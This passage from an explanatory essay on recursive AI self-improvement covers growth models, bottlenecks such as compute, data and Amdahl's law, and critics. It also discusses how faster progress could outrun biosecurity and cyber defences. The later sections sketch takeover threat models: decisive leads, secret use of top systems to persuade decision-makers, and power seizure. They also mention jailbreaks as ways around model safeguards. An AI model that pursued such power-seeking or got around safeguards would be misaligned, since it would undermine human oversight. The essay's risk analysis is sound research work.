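The number of chips would not stay fixed, since better AI earns money that buys more of them. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, add this economic loop, as well as loops between different fields of research. Improvement is then self-sustaining if all the loops together outweigh diminishing returns. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors was enough to produce a singularity within six years. A software loop that would die out alone could therefore be part of a larger process that speeds up, though that process would have to wait for new data centres.

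### How long each round takes

These equations treat improvement as continuous, as if every small gain took effect immediately. In practice, a company has to train and test a new model before that model can help build the next. Ord calls the time this cycle takes the generation time. He compares the process to a microphone picking up sound from its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps about a tenth of a second apart, because the sound has to travel back to the microphone before it can be amplified again.

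If the generation time is constant, A cannot become infinite by any given date, however large the gains are. Only a finite number of rounds fit into the time available, and each adds a finite amount. If A starts at 2 and each round adds A² to it, A grows to 6, 42, 1,806 and, after four rounds, more than three million. In the continuous version of the same rule, A would become infinite halfway through the first round.

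Ord's theorem gives the exact conditions for a singularity when improvement comes in rounds. Let Tₙ be the length of round n and ΔAₙ the gain it brings. The curve reaches a vertical asymptote if, and only if, both of these hold:

- T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … adds up to a finite time (the Zeno condition).
- ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … grows beyond every limit (the boundlessness condition).

The first condition allows infinitely many rounds by a certain date, and the second ensures that their gains add up to infinity. A singularity requires both. If each round takes half as long as the one before, a gain of one unit per round is enough for a singularity. But if the rounds take 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their total length has no limit, so there is no singularity even if each round multiplies A by 2^A. As long as the gains do not shrink too quickly, whether there is a singularity depends almost entirely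 on how quickly the rounds shorten.

A 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff meets both conditions. He imagined AI researchers that design faster chips and then run on them. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the second takes one, because the researchers now think twice as fast. The third takes six months, and so on, with the singularity arriving after four years. But chip factories would still take time to build, even if the researchers designing the chips thought much faster.

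Ord thinks generation times are highly unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. Replacing the machines that print chips takes decades, and better pre-training takes months. An agent can rewrite its scaffolding in seconds, but the gains soon run out if the model stays the same. If each loop takes some minimum time, growth cannot reach a vertical asymptote, though it can still be faster than exponential, as in the series that passed three million in four rounds. Li and colleagues reach a similar result by adding a fixed delay to the research model. When r is above 1, the number of times A has doubled (its logarithm) grows exponentially in the long run, multiplying by roughly r each delay period.

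Ord finds a milder course plausible. If each round improves A by a constant percentage, growth is faster than exponential only while automation is shortening the rounds. Once the rounds reach their minimum length, growth becomes exponential at machine speed, then levels off as A approaches some ceiling.

Progress can be dangerously fast even without an asymptote. Ord points out that a tenfold speed-up, with no change in the shape of the curve, would produce a decade of progress each year. The theorem is more useful for showing that the length of the loop deserves as much attention as the size of the gains. Ord suggests that governments could require frontier companies to report this length.

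### Burtsev's criticality number

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, by Burtsev (2026), treats the whole laboratory as the thing that improves, including the staff. It borrows an idea from epidemiology. An outbreak grows if each infected person infects more than one other on average, and Burtsev's criticality number applies the same test to improvements:

R = χ × a / σ

Here, a measures how much a small gain in AI capability would raise research productivity if nothing got in the way. A fraction χ (chi) of this benefit survives testing, integration and training and reaches the next system. The term σ (sigma) measures how much harder the same gain makes the next one to find. A small gain leads to further gains, which grow from round to round if R is above 1 and fade if R is below 1.

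When AI does all the work in the research model, a equals λ, σ equals β, and there are no losses, so R equals r. Burtsev's version adds losses and lets all three quantities change as capability rises.

Suppose that a 1% gain in capability makes research 1.2% more productive but makes the next gain 1% harder to find. If a laboratory realises three-quarters of the productivity benefit, R is 0.9. If it then speeds up its review of AI-written code and realises nine-tenths, R rises to 1.08, and the laboratory passes the critical point of 1 with the same model. The critical point therefore need not fall at any particular level of capability. A laboratory with a weaker model could be past it while one with a stronger model but a slower process is not. Improvement can become self-sustaining with people still involved, as long as they evaluate and use the AI's work efficiently. Even a highly autonomous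 system can fall short if its results keep failing their tests.

Improvement may become self-sustaining across several companies without being self-sustaining within any one of them. If two laboratories each have an R of 0.7 from their own work, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's published results, shared tools or departing staff, their combined R is 1.1. Each laboratory would measure only 0.7 if it examined its own work alone.

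Fast progress is poor evidence that R has passed 1. More staff and chips speed up the feedback but also use up the easy ideas faster, and in Burtsev's basic model these two effects on R cancel out. A process with R just above 1 can also look like ordinary progress, because a gain multiplies by at most R in each round, however many researchers work on it. If R is 1.2 and each round lasts six months, an initial advantage takes about two years to double.

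Burtsev also simulated progress from the present to two markers: artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning broad competence across a chosen set of tasks, and superintelligence, well above it. Without feedback from AI, superintelligence comes 72 years after AGI. Weak feedback, with R below 1 throughout, shortens the gap to 53 years. Stronger feedback shortens it to 12 years, even though R rises only slightly above 1 and falls back well before AGI. The strongest feedback shortens it to less than half a year. In every run where R passes 1, it later falls again because each approach to building AI eventually runs out of easy improvements, though a new architecture could raise it once more.

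The dates mean little because Burtsev chose the parameters for illustration and nobody has yet measured a, χ or σ directly, but the pattern is more informative. Feedback below the threshold can still bring progress forward by decades. A period above the threshold can end before AI reaches the level that people worry about, and still shorten the remaining time to that level. Both findings count against treating the critical point as the point where danger begins.

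### Efficiency is not intelligence

The machines Good imagined became ever more intelligent, but A in the research model measures efficiency. If A rises a thousandfold, the same chips can do a thousand times as much research of the same kind, so Ord calls this an efficiency explosion, or a labour explosion. A thousand competent researchers will get through many more experiments than one, but they may all miss an idea that a better researcher would have had.

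Ord sees the model as something of a lower bound on progress, because the AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent, and the best strategy presumably includes both. This is reasonable if the rest of the model is right. But the bound holds only for given values of λ and β, and actual progress could be slower if ideas get harder to find faster than the model assumes.

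Researchers model efficiency partly because intelligence has no agreed scale, and whether AI progress is "faster than exponential" can depend on the scale chosen. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose ratings on the standard Elo scale have risen in roughly a straight line. Because Elo is logarithmic, the programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent have risen exponentially. This is less of a problem with efficiency, because doing the same work with half the computing power means the same thing at every level.

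Even a real singularity in a measure may be harmless. For example, the average time an AI system works before it makes a mistake goes to infinity as its reliability approaches 100%, but an infinite value would only mean that the system no longer makes mistakes on one kind of task. Ord warns that the time horizon, a popular measure of the length of tasks AI systems can complete, behaves somewhat like this. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on tasks like those in the test, but it could still be bad at learning from few examples or at having original ideas.

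Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI's ability to improve algorithms may grow separately from its other abilities. Algorithms are easy to test, so AI could become extremely good at making training more efficient while improving slowly at work whose quality is hard to judge. Software efficiency would then accelerate without a similar acceleration in broad capabilities or the economy. Anyone who infers danger from r therefore also has to show that the extra efficiency leads to abilities that could do harm.

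The exponents are unlikely to stay constant, either. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI will probably be better at improving some parts of training than others, which makes temporary spurts likely. A spurt fades once the parts that AI can improve make up little of the total cost, as the kernel did in Gemini's training. The research model also counts only the chips that AI researchers run on, not the chips their experiments need.

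## What could slow or stop the feedback

For AI research to speed itself up, r has to be above 1 and nothing else the work needs can run short. Experiments need chips, training needs data and time, and some tasks may still need people. The effect of a shortage depends on whether the delay it causes grows as AI improves. Progress can still accelerate, though later, if every step takes twice as long as expected, but a delay that grows with each step can end the acceleration.

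### Diminishing returns

Chan and colleagues take their values of r from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), an article for the research group Epoch AI. Ho and Whitfill compared the growth of software efficiency with the growth of research effort. If effort doubles twice while efficiency doubles three times, for example, r is about 1.5. They measured effort by counting the papers published in each field. Their central estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models lie between 1.2 and 1.9, with language models the highest. The 90% range for language models runs from 1.07 to 3.21. The ranges for the other two fields start at 0.73 and 0.38, so r could easily be below 1 in those fields.

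A count of papers is a crude measure of effort. Modern language models rely on residual connections, an idea that came largely from computer vision, so counting only papers on language misses some of the work behind them. Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second measure, based on OpenAI's spending and staff between 2022 and 2025. Computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year, staff 2.3-fold and software efficiency threefold. With computing power at two-thirds of the research budget, these figures give an r of about 0.96. The article therefore supports an r of either 1.9 for language models or just under 1, depending on how effort is measured.

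To estimate the speed of progress from r, Chan and colleagues averaged the paper-based estimates for the three fields, which gave λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. After full automation, each doubling of software efficiency would take about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half. These estimates assume that r stays constant and no other bottleneck appears.

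However, the λ value of 1.40 is oddly high. λ allows for crowding, so it should normally be below 1, but at 1.40 twice as many researchers would produce 2.6 times as much. With λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, as in the earlier worked example, r is almost the same, but the tenfold speed-up takes about 31 months instead of 17. The forecast of a year and a half is therefore even less certain than r.

Another problem is that the data come from years when computing power grew very quickly, and some improvements help only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that pre-training algorithms became 2.5 times as efficient each year at the largest scale, but only 1.5 times at small scale. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) mostly expresses confidence that the loop would keep accelerating, but it acknowledges that algorithms might improve only half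 as fast if training compute stopped growing. That would halve r, which "could very plausibly block" the acceleration. Halving Ho and Whitfill's central estimates gives 0.6 to 0.95, which is below the threshold in all three fields.

Cunningham and colleagues offer a more hopeful reading of the same evidence. Developers may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because they expected their runs to keep growing. If computing power stopped growing, developers would have a reason to look for other kinds, though nobody knows how many exist.

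### Compute for experiments

An AI researcher with a new idea still needs computing power to test it. In a software-driven acceleration, the number of researchers would grow quickly while the stock of chips hardly changed. The effect depends on whether labour and experiment compute are substitutes, so that better thinking makes up for fewer experiments, or complements, so that the extra researchers mostly wait for computing time.

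In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to answer the title's question by studying how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek balanced computing power and researchers between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over those years, and the question is how far the companies shifted towards it. The elasticity of substitution, σ (unrelated to Burtsev's σ), is the percentage by which compute per researcher rises when researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute. If σ is above 1, the two are substitutes, and an explosion needs only r > 1. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and fixed computing power caps research effort. Progress could then speed up without limit only if each discovery made the next one easier, in which case human researchers could set off an explosion without AI.

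When Whitfill and Wu counted raw computing power as the input, they estimated σ at 2.58, a value that makes an explosion possible. When they counted the number of experiments a company can run near the scale of its latest model, they estimated σ at −0.10. In theory σ cannot be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and if σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. The estimates differ because the largest training runs grew so fast that an experiment near the frontier became more expensive, even though a unit of computing power became cheaper. The price of such an experiment also rose faster than wages.

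How much limited computing power would slow the feedback depends on how large an experiment has to be. Suppose a company has as much computing power for research as for its main training run. If a test at a thousandth of full scale shows whether an idea works, the company can run a thousand tests, and brilliant researchers can learn a lot from a thousand well-chosen tests. If the test has to be full scale, the company can run only one. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small runs, but may learn little from them about what works at the frontier.

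Eth and Davidson (2025) reply in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that better algorithms have historically also reduced the compute that experiments need. Whitfill and Wu answer that the same algorithms also make the main training run more powerful, so the company can still run only as many frontier experiments as before. Both points seem right. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to repeat last year's experiment, but not the compute needed to find out what works in this year's best model.

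The data are too weak to settle the matter, with only 27 observations, one for each company and year. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, the ratio that one press report gave for OpenAI in 2024. They warn that the frontier estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed. According to a later estimate, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used about 90% of its 2024 research and development compute for experiments and 10% for final training runs.

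Even if labour and compute are complements, the ceiling may be high. Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* gives an example in which an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress about 30 times as fast. This corresponds to a σ of about 0.83. If labour and compute start with equal weight, the greatest possible speed-up is

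2^(σ/(1 − σ)).

This is 2 when σ is 0.5, 16 when σ is 0.8, and 512 when σ is 0.9. A small error in σ can therefore change the result from a modest gain to an upheaval. A ceiling of 30 would rule out a mathematical singularity, but not an intelligence explosion.

Ho and Whitfill also consider the intermediate case, where σ equals 1. Scarce compute then slows progress without capping it, and r must be multiplied by labour's share of the research budget, which is about a third. This brings all their estimates below 1. Anyone who cites r values of 1.2 to 1.9 as evidence for an explosion is therefore also assuming that AI researchers can make up for a lack of chips.

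### Tasks that resist automation

If AI speeds up only part of a job, the rest limits the gain. Computer architects call this Amdahl's law:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on work that gets faster, and s is how many times faster that work gets. If 90% of the work becomes 100 times faster and 10% stays the same, the whole job takes 0.1 + 0.009 = 0.109 of the original time, so it is about 9 times faster. For the same reason, a much faster kernel reduced Gemini's training time only slightly.

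| Share of work that AI speeds up | Speed-up if that share is 100 times faster | Speed-up if that share takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2 |
| 90% | 9 | 10 |
| 99% | 50 | 100 |
| 100% | 100 | No limit |

Once 90% of the work is automated, making the AI faster hardly helps, but automating half of the remaining work nearly doubles the overall speed. The usual reply to Amdahl's law is that companies would therefore focus on automating the remaining tasks, so their share would keep shrinking. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this by assuming that, as AI improves, each chip does more research and the share of tasks that only people can do falls. Whether an explosion occurs then depends on how quickly that share falls, though the model leaves out compute for experiments. According to Chan and colleagues, earlier modelling by Davidson and colleagues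 found that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could produce an explosion despite such bottlenecks.

Nobody has good data on which research tasks will be hardest to automate. The usual suggestion is judging what to try next. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison by Anthropic in which its model Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models. AI can evidently exercise this kind of judgement, although choosing a next step is easier than choosing what a laboratory should work on for the next two years.

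### Data

Chan and colleagues expect new internet text to fall short of what AI training needs after 2028, even if AI progress doesn't speed up. Forethought doesn't expect the shortage to stop the feedback loop, because better software gets the same ability from less data, and researchers can use the same data in many experiments. Forethought takes two other problems more seriously.

A shortage of good training data could slow the feedback in two ways. First, developers have so far improved their data mainly by drawing on what people already know, for instance by paying former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations. Once AI is better than the experts, it can't improve by copying them and has to produce better examples than any it has seen. Second, AI may invent techniques that its successors have little data about. Today's models can work with the transformer, the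 design most of them use, because people have written millions of explanations and programs about it. Nobody has written these for a technique that an AI invented last week, so the next model may be worse at using it. Forethought calls the effort needed to make up for this a "paradigm tax".

Forethought argues that both problems make every step harder by roughly the same proportion. If every step takes 50% longer, each is still shorter than the last. This holds only if the percentage stays constant. In the earlier example with r at 1.4, each doubling took 13% less time than the one before. If the data problem added another 15% to the length of each successive doubling, the acceleration would disappear. Forethought gives reasons to expect a constant delay but no measurements, and inventing good training data could well get harder as AI moves further from anything people have done.

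Sceptics doubt that the loop would get that far. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, the former GovAI researcher Tom Reed argues that AI research consists of many skills that people learn on the job and never write down, such as running a huge computing cluster or coordinating dozens of projects. He says that recording experts at work to get training data would take months, and that the first attempt would probably fail. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds reinforcement learning environments for AI developers, says that a shortage of human experts already limits how fast the company can work. Forethought also thinks that data could significantly delay the automation of AI research, but that it would only slow progress after that, probably by less than a factor of two.

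### Long training runs

A large training run can take three months or more, which limits how short the generation time can get. In Chan and colleagues' forecast, the third doubling of software efficiency takes less than three months, and the ninth takes about two weeks. By then, most of the gains would have to come from changes that don't require training a new model from scratch.

A company can speed up AI progress without waiting for a training run of the usual length. It can keep improving the same model through post-training, or reduce the computing power needed to run it, which lets the company run more AI researchers at once. It can also use more efficient algorithms to reach a given ability in a shorter run. Chan and colleagues say there is no direct evidence on how far these methods can go. A company that uses its efficiency gains to train faster gives up some of the extra capability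 it could have had from a run of the usual length.

### Chollet's and Lambert's objections

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the programming library Keras, rejects the idea of an intelligence explosion. In *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), he attributes the idea to a deep misunderstanding of intelligence and of how self-improving systems behave. In an interview, AI Podcast Clips' *François Chollet*, he calls self-improvement "absolutely a real thing" but says it doesn't lead to an explosion, because no system exists in isolation and improving one part turns another into the bottleneck. This argument extends Amdahl's law beyond the laboratory to everything the system depends on.

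*The Singularity is not coming* (Chollet, 2012) mathematically models an AI that researches AI and builds each discovery into itself. Its discoveries speed up its work, but each one matters less than the last by a constant factor, and its rate of progress falls towards zero. With exponentially growing resources, it could progress steadily, which is how Chollet thinks science as a whole has advanced.

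This result follows from the model's main assumption. If each discovery is worth, say, half as much as the one before, all future discoveries together are worth no more than the last one, so the speed-up they can provide is limited. Chollet says that he had no data for the model, and he acknowledges that progress could be exponential for a while if many big discoveries remain. Even a temporary burst could be enough to cause the harm people worry about.

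The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) disputes the claim in Chollet's 2017 essay that all intelligence is specialised. It argues that human brains evolved on Earth but also work on the Moon because the same regularities hold there. It also cites AlphaGo Zero, which surpassed centuries of human knowledge of Go in three days of playing against itself. This is a good answer to the view that AI must learn everything from human culture, but research laboratories mostly lack the automatic score that Go provides. Chollet's point about bottlenecks also holds whether or not intelligence is specialised.

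Nathan Lambert, who trains language models and writes the newsletter Interconnects, accepts that AI is now central to building AI. But Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, expects progress to look "more linear than exponential" in retrospect, because the loop loses something in each cycle. Agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's error on a test, but the best researchers make many ideas work together without making anything else worse. He estimates that over 90% of the difficulty of post-training is in the last 1–3% of performance. He remembers similar excitement during his doctorate about AutoML, software that searches for better model designs, but it never changed his job.

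Lambert also applies Amdahl's law to agents. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents, and some people can make use of 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 useful tasks a day. He expects AI managers to have the same problem, since copies of one model tend to have similar ideas. r already includes part of this effect, because λ measures crowding. But the estimates of λ are based on human researchers, who have different training and opinions, and a million copies of one model might duplicate each other's work much more.

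Lambert's remaining friction, which he doesn't consider substantial, is that people will keep control of the budget. Companies may let agents run small experiments freely, but are unlikely to hand them billions of dollars' worth of computing power. This seems to count more against full autonomy than against fast progress, since a person can approve a large training run in an afternoon. His point about narrow scores is stronger, because the systems described earlier also improved most where a machine could check the result.

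### How close the loop is to sustaining itself

Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the whole loop at once. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration multiplies three quantities:

r × (extra research effort from more capable AI) × (extra capability from more efficient algorithms) > 1

One analysis measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Making algorithms about 2.7 times as efficient adds roughly 6.5 points. The analysis assumes that software efficiency grows in proportion to research effort (r = 1), because both had been tripling every year. To sustain the feedback, a gain of 6.5 points would have to raise research effort by a factor of 2.7, or about 15% per point.

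The actual productivity gain seems to be lower than 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8, from 2026, scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Over roughly that period, Anthropic's staff went from little measurable benefit from AI to a reported fourfold increase in productivity, or about 9% per point, compounded. A gain of 15% per point would have made them more than nine times as productive.

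Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, and research effort depends on chips as well as staff, so the true value may be well below 9%. But the threshold depends on r. If r is 1.9, Ho and Whitfill's central estimate for language models, the threshold falls to about 8%, and the loop would already have passed it. The 9% is also an average over a period in which AI became steadily more useful. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The loop was probably not yet sustaining itself, but the uncertainty in r alone is larger than the gap between the 9% and the threshold.

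### What would tell the sides apart

Much of this disagreement is about facts that AI companies could find out.

| Observation | If the bottleneck is real | If it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Research teams get randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute | Extra labour alone achieves little | Extra labour makes up for missing compute |
| Developers repeat successful small experiments at full scale | Many of the gains shrink or vanish | Most of the gains carry over |
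| Training compute grows more slowly for a few years | Software efficiency also improves more slowly | It improves as fast as before |
| Models have to use techniques newer than their training data | They need a large new body of examples | A short description is enough |
| Companies measure research effort per point of capability | It levels off below the threshold | It keeps rising and passes the threshold |

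Ho and Whitfill propose the first two experiments. The second is expensive because testing an idea at the frontier can cost as much as a frontier training run, which only a few companies can afford. Cunningham and colleagues suggest starting much more cheaply, by asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling the researchers alone would achieve nearly as much as doubling both, compute is not yet the bottleneck. The managers' answers would be less useful for predicting the effect of a thousand times as many researchers, since nobody has managed a laboratory that large.

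## How faster progress could outrun society's response

If AI progress ran ten times as fast as it does now, a year's worth would take about five weeks. Chan and colleagues think this speed would itself be dangerous, because AI would acquire any harmful abilities sooner and people would have less time to prepare. Ord does not expect preparation to speed up by the same factor. He argues that RSI would probably speed up the work that creates risks more than the work that reduces them, such as safety research, deliberation inside companies, and society's efforts to understand what is happening.

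### Designing a virus and distributing a vaccine

AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, but vaccine design is already fast. Once scientists know a pathogen's genetic sequence, they can design the code for an mRNA vaccine in hours, according to the defence publication War on the Rocks (2026). The first Covid-19 vaccines still took about eleven months to reach the public after scientists published the virus's genome. Trials and manufacturing took nearly all of that time, so an AI that designed vaccines instantly would have saved very little. Even after a vaccine is approved, people have to make, ship and administer every dose, while the virus copies itself and spreads on its own.

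Attackers have physical work to do as well. Someone with laboratory skills has to make the virus from a computer design, and AI may not speed that up much either. But attackers have finished this work by the time the virus gets out, which is roughly when defenders start most of theirs. If an outbreak doubles every week, 100 cases become about 100,000 in ten weeks, long before a vaccine trial is likely to finish.

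Defenders therefore gain most from preparing in advance. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) describes a proposal from the research organisation RAND for tiered access to biological data, which would let only legitimate scientists use the datasets most helpful to an attacker. Companies already keep much of their data private, so the greater concern is open data and tools from universities and research institutes. Restricting these could slow ordinary science, but a government can do so years before a model makes it necessary, whereas it can't prepare a vaccine against an unknown virus. Chan and colleagues worry that models that can help with biological attacks could arrive before adequate safeguards.

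A more hopeful article in War on the Rocks argues that mRNA technology could be decisive against engineered threats. According to *You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also thinks it conceivable that new technology will shift the balance in biology towards defence. To do that, the technology would have to shorten trials, production and delivery, since design already takes little time.

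Computer security is different because attackers and defenders can both use AI to work faster. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine published arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyber conflict and nine that defenders do. Which side has the advantage may depend on how much both invest. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) models attacks that exploit software flaws and finds that growing investment favours attackers at first and defenders later.

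Suppose, for example, that a program has ten flaws, an attacker and a defender each have the same chance of finding any one of them, and the attacker can use only those the defender missed. If both sides find 10% of the flaws, the attacker has 0.9 usable flaws on average. That number rises to 2.5 when both find 50%, then falls to 0.9 at 90% and 0.1 at 99%. Faster AI progress could help by shortening the middle period, when the attacker has the most usable flaws.

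This works only if people install repairs as quickly as AI finds flaws, and Chan and colleagues expect that human procedures could slow defenders down. The think tank CNAS (2025) points out that attackers can also tolerate unreliable AI better than defenders can. A failed attack may do the attacker little harm, whereas a faulty repair can shut down the system it was meant to protect.

### How much speed it takes to fall behind

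Suppose that, at today's pace of AI progress, a dangerous ability is 48 months away and a defence against it takes 36 months. AI can speed up 18 months of the defence work, but not the other 18, which are spent on building, testing and passing laws. If progress runs s times as fast as today, the dangerous ability arrives after 48/s months and the defence is ready after 18 + 18/s months.

*On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* considers cases in which automated research makes efficiency gains come 20% faster, twice as fast or ten times as fast, and regards the last as unlikely. The three cases give very different results in this example.

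| Speed of AI progress | Threat arrives | Defence is ready | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| As today | 48 months | 36 months | 12 months to spare |
| 1.2 times | 40 months | 33 months | 7 months to spare |
| 2 times | 24 months | 27 months | 3 months unprotected |
| 10 times | 5 months | 20 months | 15 months unprotected |

The defence starts to arrive late when progress reaches about 1.67 times today's pace. Nothing special happens to AI at that speed, and the figure would be different for another danger. With many dangers, some defences would start to arrive late after a modest speed-up and others only after a large one, so the total risk would rise gradually.

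However fast progress gets, this gap can't exceed 18 months, the time needed for the physical and legal work. But several such gaps could open at once, and the same laboratories, factories and officials would have to deal with all of them. If people had started the physical and legal work 15 months before the speed-up, the defence would be ready in time even at ten times today's pace.

### Larger jumps and wider leads

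People often learn how to make a technology safe by studying the problems in earlier versions. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, gives the example of jailbreaks, which are ways of getting around a model's safeguards. At present, developers can fix a jailbreak in the next version. If progress were fast enough, they might not have a fix before the system became too powerful to modify safely.

Ord expects RSI to make each new model a larger jump from the last, which would remove the chance to learn from the ill effects of moderately powerful systems. At ten times today's pace, a company that releases a model every six months would put five years of progress into each one. It could release smaller steps every 18 days instead, but then nobody would have much time to see what each version did. Either way, society would have a tenth as much time to learn from the same amount of progress. If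 progress only doubled in speed, society would have half as much time, so some of that chance would remain.

Faster progress also turns the same lead in time into a larger lead in capability. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate from May 2026 that open models trail the best closed ones by four months. If both groups progressed ten times as fast and stayed four months apart, the gap would equal 40 months of progress at today's pace. That's roughly the difference between the models that supplied snippets of code in 2023 and those that led small research projects in 2026. Ord thinks such a gap would make a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

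Chan and colleagues argue that the existing checks between states, companies and branches of government work only while none of them can vastly out-think and out-execute the others. A state could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, for instance in cyberspace. People with secret access to the best systems could use them to persuade key decision-makers. In the longer run, a government that automated its main functions would need fewer people's cooperation, which would make it easier for someone to seize or keep power. Fear of a rival gaining a decisive lead could also provoke a state to threaten or take pre-emptive action, even without an intelligence explosion, if it believed one was coming.

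A company's lead is harder to keep because ideas leak, employees change jobs, and companies need to sell their models to pay for them. But the four-month estimate comes from a period when companies sold access to very capable models, and competitors could learn from their output. If a company kept its best model for its own research, competitors would find it harder to catch up, and outsiders would find it harder to tell how far ahead it was.

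### The case for a gradual rise

Chan and colleagues call an intelligence explosion "a qualitative shift" from the rapid but largely steady progress of recent years. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made the best-known case for a more gradual change in his 2018 post *Takeoff Speeds*. He predicts that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, whereas doubling at 3% a year takes more than twenty years.

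Christiano expected a slow takeoff because someone will probably build a slightly worse AI before anyone builds an extremely powerful one. That earlier system would already be useful enough to change the economy and would help to improve AI. People would therefore see enormous changes before the most powerful systems arrived. This takeoff is "slow" only compared with one that takes weeks or months, and Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

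Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that a technology can be nearly finished and still have almost no effect. His example was chimpanzees, whose brains are much like ours but who have made no progress towards reaching the Moon. Christiano had argued that evolution didn't select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas developers are trying to make AI useful, and progress tends to be smoother in whatever people are working to improve. This seems right for the abilities that companies sell, but it is less reassuring about an ability such as designing pathogens, which may appear as a by-product of general improvement and so might not develop smoothly.

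Gradual progress may also give little economic warning. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and the rest. Suppose the AI part starts at 1% of the total and doubles every year, while the rest grows by 3% a year. The whole economy grows by 4% in the first year and 5% in the second, which would hardly stand out, but by 37% in the seventh. This takeoff still counts as slow by Christiano's test.

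*Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares AI progress to the slope of Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep. In the forecast it discusses, AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year. Even without a sudden jump, three or four years is not long for passing laws or building factories.

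### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, take a different gradualist view, which depends less on how fast AI improves. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, divides a technology's effect on the economy into four stages: new capabilities, products that use them, early adoption, and the reorganisation of work. He expects the last stage to take decades. When factories adopted electricity, for example, owners first tried replacing their steam engines with electric generators, which didn't work. It took 40 years to develop factories laid out around the assembly line, which electricity had made possible.

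Narayanan applies the same reasoning to the idea that superintelligence would cure cancer. The hard part of developing a treatment is the clinical trials, which often involve thousands of people and take 10 to 15 years. A better model in a laboratory doesn't remove that delay. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* likewise argues that the obstacles outside model development are structural, and that faster model improvement doesn't remove them.

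Narayanan has become more guarded about whether RSI could be an exception. In an interview after the launch of GPT-5, which O'Reilly quotes, he said that he and Kapoor did not expect RSI to break the pattern of slow adoption. In July 2026 he described their framework as correct "unless and until" a discontinuity occurs, such as one caused by RSI. He still argued that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. Like Cunningham and colleagues, he expects near-term RSI to improve efficiency more than abilities that are hard to test, such as creativity.

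The slow pace at which organisations adapt to AI is a strong argument against sudden mass unemployment, but it doesn't help much against the danger that AI will advance faster than society can respond. The regulators, hospitals and vaccine factories that defend society also adapt slowly, and the long clinical trials that delay the benefits of AI also delay vaccines. An attacker doesn't need the economy to reorganise, and a small group that uses AI successfully once may do enormous harm. Slow adaptation is reassuring only if it holds back attackers about as much as defenders. Attackers are held back to some extent because they need materials and laboratory skills, but they don't have to wait for official approval as vaccine makers do.

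Narayanan also stresses that people can choose how much authority to give AI. He thinks a future in which AI systems own and run companies would be catastrophic for human dignity and democracy even if the systems were well behaved, and he wants policy and politics to prevent it. His argument is a good answer to the fear that institutions will have to hand over control because the technology is ready, but it doesn't cover attackers who ignore the policy or a company that uses its best systems in secret.

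The strongest argument for the gradual view is that a capability is equally dangerous whoever built it. A model that can guide an amateur through making a pathogen is just as dangerous if people wrote all of its training code. But the harm a capability does also depends on the defences in place when it arrives. The threat is the same in every row of the table above, and only the dates differ. RSI's effect on the speed of progress matters because it changes those dates.

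### What each side has to assume

The duration of a speed-up matters as well as its size, because a short burst may not bring much progress forward. If AI progressed ten times as fast for two months, dangerous abilities would arrive 18 months earlier. If it progressed twice as fast for three years, they would arrive three years earlier. The longer, milder speed-up brings these abilities sooner but leaves society far more time to notice and respond while it is under way.

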